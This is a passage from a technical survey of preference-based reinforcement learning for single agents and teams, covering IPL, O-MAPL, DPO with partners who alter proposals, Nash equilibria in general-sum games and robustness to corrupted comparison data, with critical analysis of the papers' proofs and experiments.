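Comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the rewards, but the action values depend on it. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises every action value by $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100c$ if $\gamma = 0.99$. IPL therefore penalises the squared implied rewards, which pulls them towards zero. Without the penalty, the score on one hopping data set fell from 74 to 10. Because of the penalty, the convergence theorem guarantees the best policy for the penalised reward, which may differ from the judge's. If a judge added up rewards in the door task,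 equally long walks would always tie, the penalty would set every reward to zero, and IPL would not favour sending the robot to the door.

On eight data sets with human preferences, IPL averaged 79 and a well-tuned reward model with the same reinforcement learning algorithm averaged 84. *Inverse Preference Learning* counts IPL as equal or better on six of the eight because it treats scores within 5 per cent as equal, but IPL scored higher on only two. IPL's results varied less between training runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2. The paper names instability during training as the method's main limitation, since $Q$ has to fit the preferences and the best policy at the same time and both keep changing.

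### From one agent to a team

Bui and colleagues start from a team version of the KL-penalised objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left( r(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\mathbf{a}_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(\mathbf{a}_t \mid s_t)} \right)\right].$$

The reference policy $\mu$ is whatever policy produced the recordings. As in DPO, the best joint policy reweights the reference, this time by the team's soft advantage:

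$$\pi^*(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \mu(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\, e^{(Q_{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf{a}) - V_{\text{tot}}(s))/\beta}, \qquad V_{\text{tot}}(s) = \beta \log \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \mu(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\, e^{Q_{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf{a})/\beta}.$$

A network that learned $Q_{\text{tot}}$ directly would have to cope with every joint action. O-MAPL instead gives each agent a local action value $q_i(o_i, a_i)$ and a local state value $v_i(o_i)$, which depend only on that agent's observation $o_i$. A mixing network then combines them linearly:

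$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i w^q_i\, q_i(o_i,a_i) + b_q, \qquad V_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i w^v_i\, v_i(o_i) + b_v.$$

The weights cannot be negative. VDN is the special case in which every weight is 1 and there are no added terms.

Three losses train these parts. The first fits the preferences. If $\mathbf{o}$ is the list of all agents' observations, the implied team reward for one recorded step is $R = Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{a}) - \gamma V_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{o}')$, and O-MAPL maximises

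$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(\sigma^+,\sigma^-)} \log \frac{e^{\sum_{\sigma^+} R}}{e^{\sum_{\sigma^+} R} + e^{\sum_{\sigma^-} R}} + \sum \phi(R), \qquad \phi(x) = x - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2.$$

The regulariser $\phi$ is highest at $x = 1$, so it pulls implied rewards towards 1, whereas IPL pulls them towards 0. In tasks of variable length, this slightly favours longer trajectories unless the comparisons favour shorter ones.

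The second loss keeps $V_{\text{tot}}$ consistent with $Q_{\text{tot}}$. The formula for $V_{\text{tot}}$ sums over all joint actions, which is impractical for large teams and impossible for continuous motor commands. O-MAPL uses the extreme-value loss instead, which needs only recorded actions:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\left[e^{z} - z - 1\right], \qquad z = \frac{Q_{\text{tot}} - V_{\text{tot}}}{\beta}.$$

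Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $V_{\text{tot}}$ to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{(Q_{\text{tot}} - V_{\text{tot}})/\beta}] = 1$, which rearranges to the formula above. The loss grows exponentially as $Q_{\text{tot}}$ rises above $V_{\text{tot}}$ but only about linearly as it falls below, so $V_{\text{tot}}$ settles near the values of the better recorded actions. If half the recorded actions have value 1 and half have value 0, $V_{\text{tot}}$ is 0.62 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.93 for $\beta = 0.1$.

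The third loss trains the policies by weighted behaviour cloning. Each agent imitates its own recorded actions, but a step counts for more if the whole team did well in it:

$$\max_{\pi_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\left[e^{(Q_{\text{tot}} - V_{\text{tot}})/\beta}\, \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\right].$$

With $\beta = 1$, a joint action worth 2 more than $V_{\text{tot}}$ has a weight of 7.4, and one worth 2 less has a weight of 0.14.

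The algorithm repeats three updates on small batches of preference pairs:

1. Adjust the local $q_i$ and the mixing network to raise $\mathcal{L}$.
2. Adjust the local $v_i$ to lower $\mathcal{J}$.
3. Adjust each policy $\pi_i$ to imitate the weighted recordings.

After training, the agents need only their policies. All three updates use both trajectories in a pair, so an agent can learn from a good step in a losing trajectory, whereas CPL would lower that step's probability. But like CPL, O-MAPL gives every agent the same weight at a given step, including an agent that acted badly while its teammates did well.

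### What the convexity results guarantee

Bui and colleagues prove that $\mathcal{L}$ is concave in the local action values and concave in the mixing weights, and that $\mathcal{J}$ is convex in the local state values. The proof uses the fact that the implied reward $R$ is linear in the $q_i$ and the log-likelihood is concave in $R$, since a concave function of a linear function is concave. They conclude that training converges to a unique solution and is stable in practice.

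The proof doesn't fully support this claim. The results hold for each set of variables while the others stay fixed, but $\mathcal{L}$ is not concave in $q$ and $w$ together. For example, with one agent and no added term, $w = 2$ and $q = 0.5$ give the same product as $w = 0.5$ and $q = 2$. At the midpoint, both values are 1.25 and the product is 1.56, so if 1 is the best product, the midpoint is worse than either end. The local values are not unique either, because raising one agent's $q_i$ and lowering another's by a matching amount leaves $Q_{\text{tot}}$ unchanged. The algorithm also alternates between two different objectives, so the good behaviour of each one doesn't guarantee that the alternation converges.

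Still, linear mixing avoids a problem that a two-layer mixing network introduces. The two-layer network passes weighted sums of the local values through a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. As a result, $\mathcal{L}$ is no longer concave in general and $\mathcal{J}$ is no longer convex. For example, take a single agent with $Q_{\text{tot}} = 1$, $\beta = 1$ and $V_{\text{tot}} = \max(v, 0)$. The loss $\mathcal{J}$ is 0.72 for every negative $v$, and it falls to 0 only as $v$ rises from 0 to 1. If $v$ starts below zero, the gradient of $\mathcal{J}$ is zero and training cannot move $v$.

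### What global-local consistency leaves out

The main theorem about policies, called global-local consistency, is that if each agent solves its own cloning problem, the product of their policies is also the best factorised solution to the team's cloning problem. This is true because the team's objective, like CPL's score, splits into one term per agent, which each agent can maximise separately. The argument holds for any mixing network, linear or nonlinear.

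An earlier way of extracting policies applied the exponential formula to each agent's local values, and the resulting "probabilities" might not add up to 1. Cloning always produces valid policies. For fixed mixing weights and factorised recordings, Bui and colleagues also derive an explicit formula for each agent's policy, which includes a correction term. By their definitions, the other agents' values appear in both the numerator and the denominator of this term and cancel, leaving only the number that makes agent $i$'s probabilities add up to 1. This contradicts their claim that the term depends on the other agents' values and so supports credit assignment. In this setting, teammates influence an agent's policy only through the joint training of the $q_i$.

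The theorem also does not say that the product policy is the best joint policy. When every agent sees the whole state, the recordings weighted by $e^{(Q_{\text{tot}} - V_{\text{tot}})/\beta}$ have exactly the distribution $\pi^*$. Separate cloning then gives each agent its marginal distribution under $\pi^*$:

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \pi^*(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. The product of these marginals equals $\pi^*$ only if $\pi^*$ factorises.

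In the matching game it does not. The results below, like the earlier ones for CPL, are original calculations from the losses. With uniformly random recordings and $\beta = 1$, each robot's marginal probability of going left is 0.366 (for a match) + 0.134 (for a mismatch) = 0.5, so the robots choose independently at random and match half the time. Lowering $\beta$ does not help. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best joint policy matches more than 99.99 per cent of the time, but its marginals are still 0.5.

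Cloning does slightly better when the recorded robots chose one side more often. If each recorded robot went left 60 per cent of the time, cloning with $\beta = 1$ raises this to 64 per cent, about the same as one round of DPO from the same starting point. Even as $\beta$ approaches zero, the figure rises only to 69 per cent, and the robots then match 57 per cent of the time. Cloning reproduces the mixture of good joint actions in the recordings and does not tend to settle on one.

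Hidden information causes the same error as in CPL. If the team's value function has access to the parcel labels during training, the robot that cannot read them learns an average of what it should do for each label and again chooses the right-hand bin 80 per cent of the time instead of 95.

### Mixing weights that depend on the joint action

The formula for local policies treats the mixing weights as constants, but in the version that Bui and colleagues train, another network produces them. The weights and the added term for $V_{\text{tot}}$ depend on all the agents' observations, and those for $Q_{\text{tot}}$ also depend on the joint action. The mixing is still linear in the local values, but $Q_{\text{tot}}$ is no longer a sum of separate contributions from each agent. The added term $b_q(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{a})$ could represent any team value even if every $q_i$ were zero.

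This means that the explicit policy formula no longer applies, and that a high $q_i$ need not indicate a good action for agent $i$, because the weights may change when the action does. An older method shows how to avoid the second problem. Wang and Zhan (2023), in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Coupled Value Factorization*, also let the weights depend on the joint action, but apply them to local advantages:

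$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{a}) = V_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{o}) + \sum_i w_i(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{a})\left(Q_i(o_i,a_i) - V_i(o_i)\right), \qquad V_i(o_i) = \max_{a_i} Q_i(o_i,a_i).$$

The local advantages are never positive and the weights are never negative, so the weighted sum is at most zero. It reaches zero when every agent picks its own best action, whatever the weights are. O-MAPL lacks this safeguard but has less need for it, because its policies imitate recordings weighted by the team's value and never maximise the $q_i$.

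The extra flexibility can improve the policies. The table shows the results of both versions on the matching game and on the table-lifting example, in which agent 2 should lift only if agent 1 does its part. The results are for random recordings, with all six comparisons equally frequent, $\beta = 1$ and no regulariser.

| Quantity | Best joint policy | O-MAPL, constant weights | O-MAPL, weights depend on the joint action |
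|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game: robots match | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Table lifting: agent 1 acts well | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| Table lifting: agent 2 acts well | 71% | 50% | 71% |

$Q_{\text{tot}}$ is additive when its weights are constant, and it then has the same error as a factorised CPL policy. Flexible weights allow it to represent the preferences exactly, which is enough in the table-lifting example to give each agent the right marginal probability. In the matching game, the robots lose the information later, when they imitate the weighted recordings separately.

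### The experiments

Bui and colleagues tested O-MAPL on 19 battles from the video game StarCraft II, where each agent commands one unit, and on three tasks from multi-agent MuJoCo, where several agents control parts of one simulated robot. They used 2,000 preference pairs for each battle and 1,000 for each robot task.

None of the labels came from people. The rule-based labels depend on which data set a trajectory came from, so a trajectory from an expert team is preferred to one from a mediocre team, even if the experts lost that battle. For StarCraft, the language model GPT-4o produced a second set of labels. Its prompt included both sides' health at the end, the numbers of deaths and the length of the battle, and instructions to prefer healthy allies and damaged enemies. Labelling all 38,000 pairs cost about 43 dollars. The prompt didn't include how the teams fought, so these labels reflect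 the results of battles rather than cooperation.

The baselines were behaviour cloning of the preferred trajectories, IPL applied to each agent independently, IPL with VDN, and a reward model followed by OMIGA, a multi-agent algorithm that learns from fixed recordings. The table gives percentage win rates. All rows except the last use rule-based labels, and the averages are calculated from the paper's 19 results.

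| Battle | O-MAPL | Reward model | IPL-VDN | Independent IPL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 64 | 74.4 ± 24.7 | 63.5 ± 24.0 | 71.1 ± 22.0 | 60.4 ± 24.7 | 59.6 ± 25.0 |
| Corridor | 93.2 ± 13.5 | 49.0 ± 22.8 | 93.9 ± 11.6 | 89.8 ± 15.4 | 89.3 ± 15.5 |
| 6 against 8 | 4.5 ± 11.0 | 1.6 ± 6.8 | 2.5 ± 7.6 | 0.2 ± 2.2 | 0.6 ± 3.8 |
| Protoss, 10 against 11 | 30.7 ± 19.8 | 18.6 ± 18.8 | 22.3 ± 21.0 | 12.5 ± 16.5 | 12.7 ± 17.4 |
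| Terran, 10 against 11 | 18.2 ± 18.7 | 11.3 ± 15.3 | 18.2 ± 19.4 | 7.2 ± 13.3 | 10.2 ± 15.4 |
| Average of 19 | 35.1 | 24.4 | 32.5 | 22.8 | 25.8 |
| Average of 19, GPT-4o labels | 38.5 | 29.5 | 35.6 | 26.6 | 29.9 |

Most of the benefit comes from training the agents' values together. Independent IPL, which applies the team's preference label to each agent separately, does worse than plain behavior cloning. IPL-VDN, which sums the agents' local values, scores about ten points higher than independent IPL, and O-MAPL's learned mixing adds fewer than three more. That small gain is at least consistent, since O-MAPL beats IPL-VDN in 16 of the 19 battles with rule-based labels and in 17 with GPT-4o labels.

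The spreads are harder to interpret. Bui and colleagues describe them as standard deviations across four training runs, but this cannot be right. In the battle of 6 against 8, independent IPL has an average win rate of 0.2% and a spread of 2.2 points, but four win rates that average 0.2% can have a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points. The figures would fit 128 batches of four battles each, with one win in total. If so, the standard error of a typical difference between two methods is about three points. Luck in individual battles would then not explain O-MAPL's lead of 8.4 points in the Protoss battle, though it might explain the lead of 3.3 points with 2 units against 64. How much the results vary between training runs is unknown.

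O-MAPL did better with GPT-4o's labels in 18 of the 19 battles, and plain cloning did better with them in all 19. The labels were probably more accurate, since they at least depended on what happened in each battle.

The reward-model baseline looks weak. On average it did slightly worse than cloning, and in the corridor battle its win rate was 49 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for cloning. The results are therefore little evidence of what a well-tuned two-stage method could do. The preprint also doesn't compare O-MAPL with a multi-agent version of CPL or DPPO, so it doesn't show whether a team learns better from a value function than from its policies' own probabilities.

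O-MAPL had the highest average return on all three robot tasks. Its lead was large for the hopping robot (1,114 against 890 for the reward model) but small for the four-legged "ant" (1,406 against 1,376 for IPL-VDN) and the third robot (4,382 against 4,288 for IPL-VDN). For the hopping robot and the ant, however, the trained team did worse on average than the trajectories it had learned from, which had average returns of 1,354 and 1,515.

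### Linear against non-linear mixing

Bui and colleagues justify linear mixing with their convexity results and with earlier findings that two-layer mixers overfit when recorded data is scarce. They report no experiment with a two-layer mixer. The best test so far comes from work on learning from rewards, where Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways of representing a team's value: a single central network, a non-linear mixer, a plain sum and separate values for each agent.

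At first their results supported the case against non-linear mixers. Even on expert recordings, the values from a non-linear mixer grew exponentially, while summed values and separate values stayed stable. If the mixer magnifies errors in the local values by more than $1/\gamma$, each update makes the errors larger, and the inflated values then distort the policy's updates too.

The researchers fixed this with a simple normalisation. They divide the squared error in the value update by $\sigma_Q^2$, where $\sigma_Q$ measures how widely the values in the current batch are spread:

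$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{\sigma_Q^2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[(Q_{\text{tot}} - y)^2\right].$$

The target $y$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Training treats $\sigma_Q$ as a constant, so dividing by it changes the size of the updates but not the solution they move toward. With this change, the non-linear mixer came first or second among four methods in 17 of 24 combinations of task, value update and policy update, compared with the 12 expected by chance. The mixer performed about as well as the other methods on the older StarCraft battles and better on two newer ones, which involve more chance. Replacing OMIGA's mixing with the non-linear mixer also improved OMIGA's results on recordings of mediocre play.

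Linear mixing is therefore not necessary for stability, at least when agents learn from rewards. A plain sum can also lead agents to make worse choices. In a two-step game where a safe choice earns 7 and a risky one can earn 8 if the agents coordinate, agents trained with the sum undervalued the risky choice and earned 7, while those trained with the non-linear mixer earned 8. This is a weaker objection to O-MAPL than to VDN, because O-MAPL's weights depend on the joint action.

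Lee and colleagues also give some support to O-MAPL's policy training. In their tests, weighted cloning was more reliable than maximising the value with a penalty for leaving the data, which sometimes led the agents into joint actions that the recordings did not contain. They think cloning preserves coordination because it covers all the behaviour in the data. That holds if the recorded teams shared one convention, but if they used different ones, covering all their behaviour produces the coin-tossing in the matching game.

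A non-linear mixer may or may not improve O-MAPL. A few thousand comparisons contain much less information than recordings with a reward at every step, so overfitting is a bigger risk. The normalisation would also need care, because dividing the values inside the Bradley-Terry formula changes the predicted preferences, whereas dividing a squared error by a constant doesn't move its minimum.

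## Partners trained apart and agents with different goals

O-MAPL, like the other methods for teams, trains all the agents together to pursue one goal. But a robot may have to carry a table with another manufacturer's robot, and a language model may advise a group of people. These partners can change or ignore what the agent proposes. They can also have their own goals, and then it is unclear what the best joint policy would be.

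### A partner who alters the agent's proposals

In an ordinary decision process, the action that the policy selects is the one that takes effect. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, use a modified-action Markov decision process, which puts a partner in between. The agent proposes $a'$, and the partner turns it into an action $a$ with probability $\pi_C(a \mid s, a')$. The actions that take effect therefore have the distribution

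$$\dot\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\, \pi_C(a \mid s, a').$$

Their example is a card puzzle. A group sees four cards, D, A, 4 and 7, and must choose the fewest cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The right answer is A and 7. If an adviser correctly recommends turning over the 7 but does not mention that the 4 is irrelevant, the group may wrongly choose A, 7 and 4.

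The paper's theorem covers DPO and a variant called identity preference optimisation (IPO), which pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely. It states that a policy trained by either method is optimal for the decision process without the partner. The proof first shows that such a policy is the best maximum-entropy policy for some reward. It then points out that the loss contains the probabilities of the agent's proposals but no term for $\pi_C$, so training adjusts $\pi$ without regard to $\dot\pi$. (The main text states the theorem for a wider family of losses than the proof covers.)

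The premise of DPO's derivation that fails is that the reward depends only on the answer the policy produced. With a partner, it depends on what the partner did with that answer. But if the partner always responds in the same way, the derivation still works, as it does for single messages in a team, with the average result of each proposal as the reward:

$$\bar r(s, a') = \sum_a \pi_C(a \mid s, a')\, r(s, a).$$

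Whether DPO favours the better action therefore depends on what the judge compares. Suppose a robot proposes a route to a partner it cannot control. The short route is worth 2 and the long one 1. The partner always accepts the long route, but takes the short one only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise stops, which is worth 0. Proposing the short route is therefore worth 0.8 on average, less than proposing the long one. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that proposes each equally often, DPO learns to propose the short route 73 per cent of the time if the judge compares the routes as planned, but 45 per cent if the judge compares what actually happened. As in teams, comparisons of actual results become outdated if the partner's behaviour changes.

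### Advisers whose groups ignore them

Nath and colleagues trained language models to advise groups on the card puzzle and on a second task, in which three people use a balance scale to work out the weights of five blocks. The adviser was supposed to make the group reconsider doubtful beliefs without giving the answer.

Language models played all the parts. GPT-4o generated the training data by writing several pieces of advice at each turn, replying to each as the group, and scoring each piece from 1 to 10 for its effect on progress. The highest- and lowest-scoring pieces formed a preference pair. This gave 56,689 pairs for the blocks and 6,000 for the card puzzle, which the researchers expanded to 68,618 by swapping letters and numbers.

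They compared DPO and IPO with PPO, two forms of imitation and their own earlier method, the Frictional Agent Alignment Framework (FAAF). FAAF's loss resembles IPO's but sums two gaps between log-ratios, one computed with a description of the group's disagreement in the model's input and one without it.

In the tests, GPT-4o-mini played the group members in 50 conversations per task. In a second condition, it was told to acknowledge the advice but not act on it. The table gives results for ordinary groups first, then for groups that ignored advice. The last column counts the facts the group agreed on about the blocks, with a penalty for errors.

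| Adviser's training | Exact card answer, % | Partial credit for cards, % | Agreed facts about blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating single turns | 35.5 / 28.3 | 80.6 / 70.2 | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Imitating whole conversations | 36.9 / 47.4 | 81.2 / 80.9 | 4.8 / 3.8 |
| PPO | 40.9 / 38.2 | 76.7 / 76.3 | 3.3 / 4.5 |
| DPO | 41.8 / 42.8 | 83.1 / 79.4 | 4.9 / 5.3 |
| IPO | 35.2 / 39.1 | 82.5 / 77.4 | 3.3 / 3.6 |
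| FAAF | 48.5 / 52.6 | 85.1 / 84.4 | 4.6 / 7.8 |

FAAF did best on most measures, which Nath and colleagues take as support for their theory. But the theory predicts that DPO and IPO will do worse when partners modify their proposals, and they did so only on partial credit. On the other two measures, both methods did slightly better when the group ignored them. The researchers suggest that groups told to acknowledge advice kept restating it, which helped them agree. The groups may also have solved much of the task by themselves. No group worked without an adviser, so the table does not show how much any adviser helped.

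FAAF's loss also has no term for the partner, so the theorem's argument applies to it as much as to DPO. Its lead must have another cause, perhaps the way it uses the description of the disagreement. The lead is also less certain than the paper's standard errors of about one percentage point for exact answers suggest, because the formula for them allows turns within a conversation to count as independent trials. With one final answer from each of 50 conversations, the standard error would be about seven points.

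### Why different goals leave CPL without a target

A partner with a fixed policy is effectively part of the environment, so the agent still has a best policy. This is no longer true when the other agent is also learning and has its own reward, a setting game theorists call a general-sum game.

Suppose two delivery robots from rival firms meet at a doorway, and each can go or wait. Each cell in the table shows robot 1's reward, then robot 2's.

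| | Robot 2 waits | Robot 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 waits | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Robot 1 goes | 2, 1 | −1, −1 |

If robot 1's current policy is to go or wait with equal probability, going has an advantage of +1 when robot 2 always waits and −1 when robot 2 always goes. So the same action in the same state can be good or bad depending on robot 2's policy.

CPL relies on the identity $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. If robot 2's policy is fixed, the identity holds for robot 1's best response to it. When both robots learn, each needs its own version of the identity, and each version depends on the other robot's policy. With $\alpha = 0.5$, three pairs of policies satisfy both versions at once. (These figures follow from the formulas and do not come from a published experiment.)

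| Robot 1 goes | Robot 2 goes | Robot 1's optimal advantage for going |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2% | −0.01 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.35 |
| 2% | 98% | −1.93 |

The three pairs correspond to the game's three Nash equilibria. Under the regret model, a judge who evaluates robot 1 has to measure its behaviour against one of these equilibria. A judge who expects robot 2 to wait will prefer that robot 1 goes, and a judge who expects robot 2 to go will prefer that robot 1 waits. Neither judge is mistaken, but CPL would treat their disagreement as noise.

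One way to handle agents with different goals is to add up their rewards, as MAGPIE does with the rewards it learns. The sum gives the agents a common goal, but in some games an agent may do better for itself by abandoning the resulting policy.

The partial-return model avoids the problem because it uses rewards, which don't depend on what either robot usually does. When robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits, for example, robot 1's reward is always 2. A trainer can therefore estimate each agent's rewards from comparisons and then look for an equilibrium. The main theoretical results on preferences in general-sum games use this approach.

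### Why data on the equilibrium are not enough

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask what a fixed set of comparisons must contain for a trainer to find a Nash equilibrium. Each comparison shows two joint trajectories and comes with one label per agent, which follows the Bradley-Terry model with that agent's own total reward. They measure success by the Nash gap, the total that agents could gain if each changed its policy alone:

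$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \sum_i \left[ \max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) \right],$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' policies. The gap is zero at an equilibrium.

With a single agent, data that covers the optimal policy can be enough, because the algorithm can be pessimistic and treat any action it knows little about as bad. In a game, the trainer also has to know whether any agent would gain by deviating from the proposed equilibrium, and recordings of the equilibrium alone do not contain this information.

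Zhang and colleagues prove this with two small games. One player picks a row and the other picks a column. The first player receives the number in that cell, and the second wants that number to be as small as possible.

| | Game 1, column $a_1$ | Game 1, column $a_2$ | Game 2, column $a_1$ | Game 2, column $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row $b_1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Row $b_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

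The equilibrium is $(a_1, b_1)$ in game 1 and $(a_2, b_2)$ in game 2. Suppose the data contain only these two joint actions. Both are worth 0.5 in both games, so the judge chooses each half the time, and we can't tell which game the players are in, however many answers we collect.

No policy does well in both games. If the row player chooses $b_1$ with probability $x$ and the column player chooses $a_1$ with probability $y$, the Nash gap is $0.5(2 - x - y)$ in game 1 and $0.5(x + y)$ in game 2. The two gaps always add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more.

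A unilateral comparison solves the problem. With the column fixed at $a_1$, the row player's judge prefers $b_1$ to $b_2$ with probability 0.62 in game 1 and 0.38 in game 2. Identifying the game by the majority of 65 answers would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time.

### Covering every one-agent deviation

Zhang and colleagues propose a condition called unilateral coverage. The data must contain enough information about the equilibrium and about every policy that one agent could switch to while the others stay with the equilibrium. This is much less than full coverage. If five agents with ten actions each have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, the equilibrium and its one-agent deviations include only 46 of the 100,000 joint actions in a given state. As with credit assignment, the comparisons need not be unilateral if other comparisons give the same information.

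Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate each agent's reward function from its labels by logistic regression, along with the range of reward functions that fit the labels reasonably well.
2. For every joint policy, calculate a pessimistic estimate of what each agent earns and an optimistic estimate of what it could earn by deviating.
3. Choose the joint policy for which these estimates are closest together.

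The difference between the two estimates, added up over agents, is very likely to be at least as large as the true Nash gap. The theorem bounds the gap of the chosen policy by a multiple of the remaining uncertainty about rewards and transitions. Only uncertainty on trajectories that arise when at most one agent leaves the equilibrium counts, so the bound does not depend on how well the data cover other behaviour. The proof assumes that rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. The algorithm is also impractical, since it has to consider every joint policy.

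The bound as printed is flawed because it includes the uncertainty about the reward itself, while comparisons determine only differences in reward. In the two small games above, this uncertainty stays above 0.3 no matter how many comparisons the data contain, so the bound never approaches zero. A corrected version should be possible because the Nash gap depends only on differences in reward. The later work on corrupted data states its condition for unilateral coverage in terms of these differences. The last step of the proof also seems to drop a factor for the number of agents.

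### Experiments with mixed data

Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler method on simulated tasks. They fitted a reward model to comparisons labelled by a program, then trained the agents with VDN and a penalty for actions that were rare in the data. They varied the mix of recordings while keeping the total fixed. In "one novice" recordings, one agent is a novice and the rest are experts. The mix column gives the shares of expert, one-novice, all-novice and random recordings, and the other columns give average returns, where higher is better.

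| Data | Mix | Spreading out | Finding targets | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 1:1:1:1 | −21.2 | −18.9 | 238.9 |
| With one-novice recordings | 2:1:0:1 | −21.0 | −18.8 | 221.8 |
| Experts and random play | 3:0:0:1 | −21.0 | −18.8 | 35.3 |
| Experts only | 4:0:0:0 | −21.0 | −29.0 | 3.4 |

The second and third rows are the most direct test of unilateral data. In the cooking game Overcooked, replacing a quarter of the data with one-novice recordings raised the return from 35 to 222 with one training algorithm and from 50 to 215 with a second. A third algorithm scored zero with both mixes. The one-novice recordings made no difference to the other two tasks in the table. When agents had to find targets that only their partner knew, adding random play to the expert data was enough. In a fourth task, a chase, the researchers found that expert play mattered more than variety.

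These experiments do not test the theorem about equilibria. The method trains the agents to maximise the sum of their rewards, and in the chase the researchers fixed the policy of the agent being chased, which turned a contest into a team task. They also measured returns rather than Nash gaps. The gain in Overcooked may arise simply because a learner needs examples of poor play to know what to avoid. Without the penalty for rare actions, the return in Overcooked was zero even with all four kinds of data, so the learner had trouble with actions outside the data.

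The method also worked less well with larger teams. On the spreading task, a trained team of four agents scored much better than random play (−31 against −51 per agent), but a trained team of seven scored slightly worse than random play (−25.5 against −23.6).

### When someone tampers with the comparisons

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to data that an attacker has altered. The attacker can inspect the whole data set and change the trajectories and labels of up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the samples. The clean data follow the same model as before, with one label per agent and linear rewards and transitions.

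Their algorithms keep the same overall plan but replace the ordinary estimates of rewards and values with versions that tolerate some false data. The paper gives three guarantees:

| What the algorithm finds | What the clean data must cover | How the error grows with $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | All directions in the space of features | Almost in proportion to $\epsilon$ |
| Nash equilibrium | One equilibrium and its one-agent deviations | In proportion to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ |
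| Coarse correlated equilibrium | One equilibrium and its one-agent deviations | In proportion to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ |

All three errors also grow with the number of agents and include a term that shrinks as the data set grows. If an attacker changes 1 per cent of the data, $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ is 0.1, so weaker coverage appears to make corruption about ten times as harmful. But the paper's summary of its bounds omits a factor that multiplies $\epsilon$ in the full theorem for the first row. This factor grows exponentially with the length of the task and exceeds 22,000 for a task of ten steps. The theorems for the other two rows do not contain it, so they may give better guarantees for long tasks despite the square root.

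With weaker coverage, the range of plausible reward functions is harder to work with. Nika and colleagues therefore search within that range for a reward function that makes the Nash gap large, and choose the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap under that function. The search depends on how the gap changes with the rewards at the true equilibrium, which is unknown, so the algorithm uses the difference between the two policies that generated the recordings as a rough substitute.

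The third row is the only one with a reasonably efficient algorithm. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents may coordinate through a shared signal, and none would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. At the doorway, a traffic light that lets each robot through half the time earns each robot 1.5 on average, versus 0.5 if both toss coins. But the robots must be able to see the light when they act, as with any shared signal.

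Nika and colleagues leave experiments to future work. Their algorithms also require features in which rewards are linear, and such features are hard to find for language models or robots.

### Equilibria without a reward function

The guarantees in both papers depend on estimated reward functions, so they do not carry over to CPL or DPO. With reward functions, the trainer can calculate what each agent would gain by deviating, but the log-probabilities of a trained policy describe only how that agent should act if the others behave as the judge assumed. Some methods also treat aligning a single language model as a two-player game, but the players are two policies competing to produce the answer the judge prefers, not agents with separate goals in a shared environment.

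MAGPIE's idealised procedure, in which judges compare one agent's policies at a time, comes closer to a direct method because it needs no reward function. But the proof that it reaches a Nash equilibrium assumes that all the agents share one return. If their goals are opposed, the procedure may never stop. Suppose one robot wants to be on the same side of a corridor as a second robot, which wants to avoid it. Each change that one robot's judge approves then gives the other robot a reason to switch sides.
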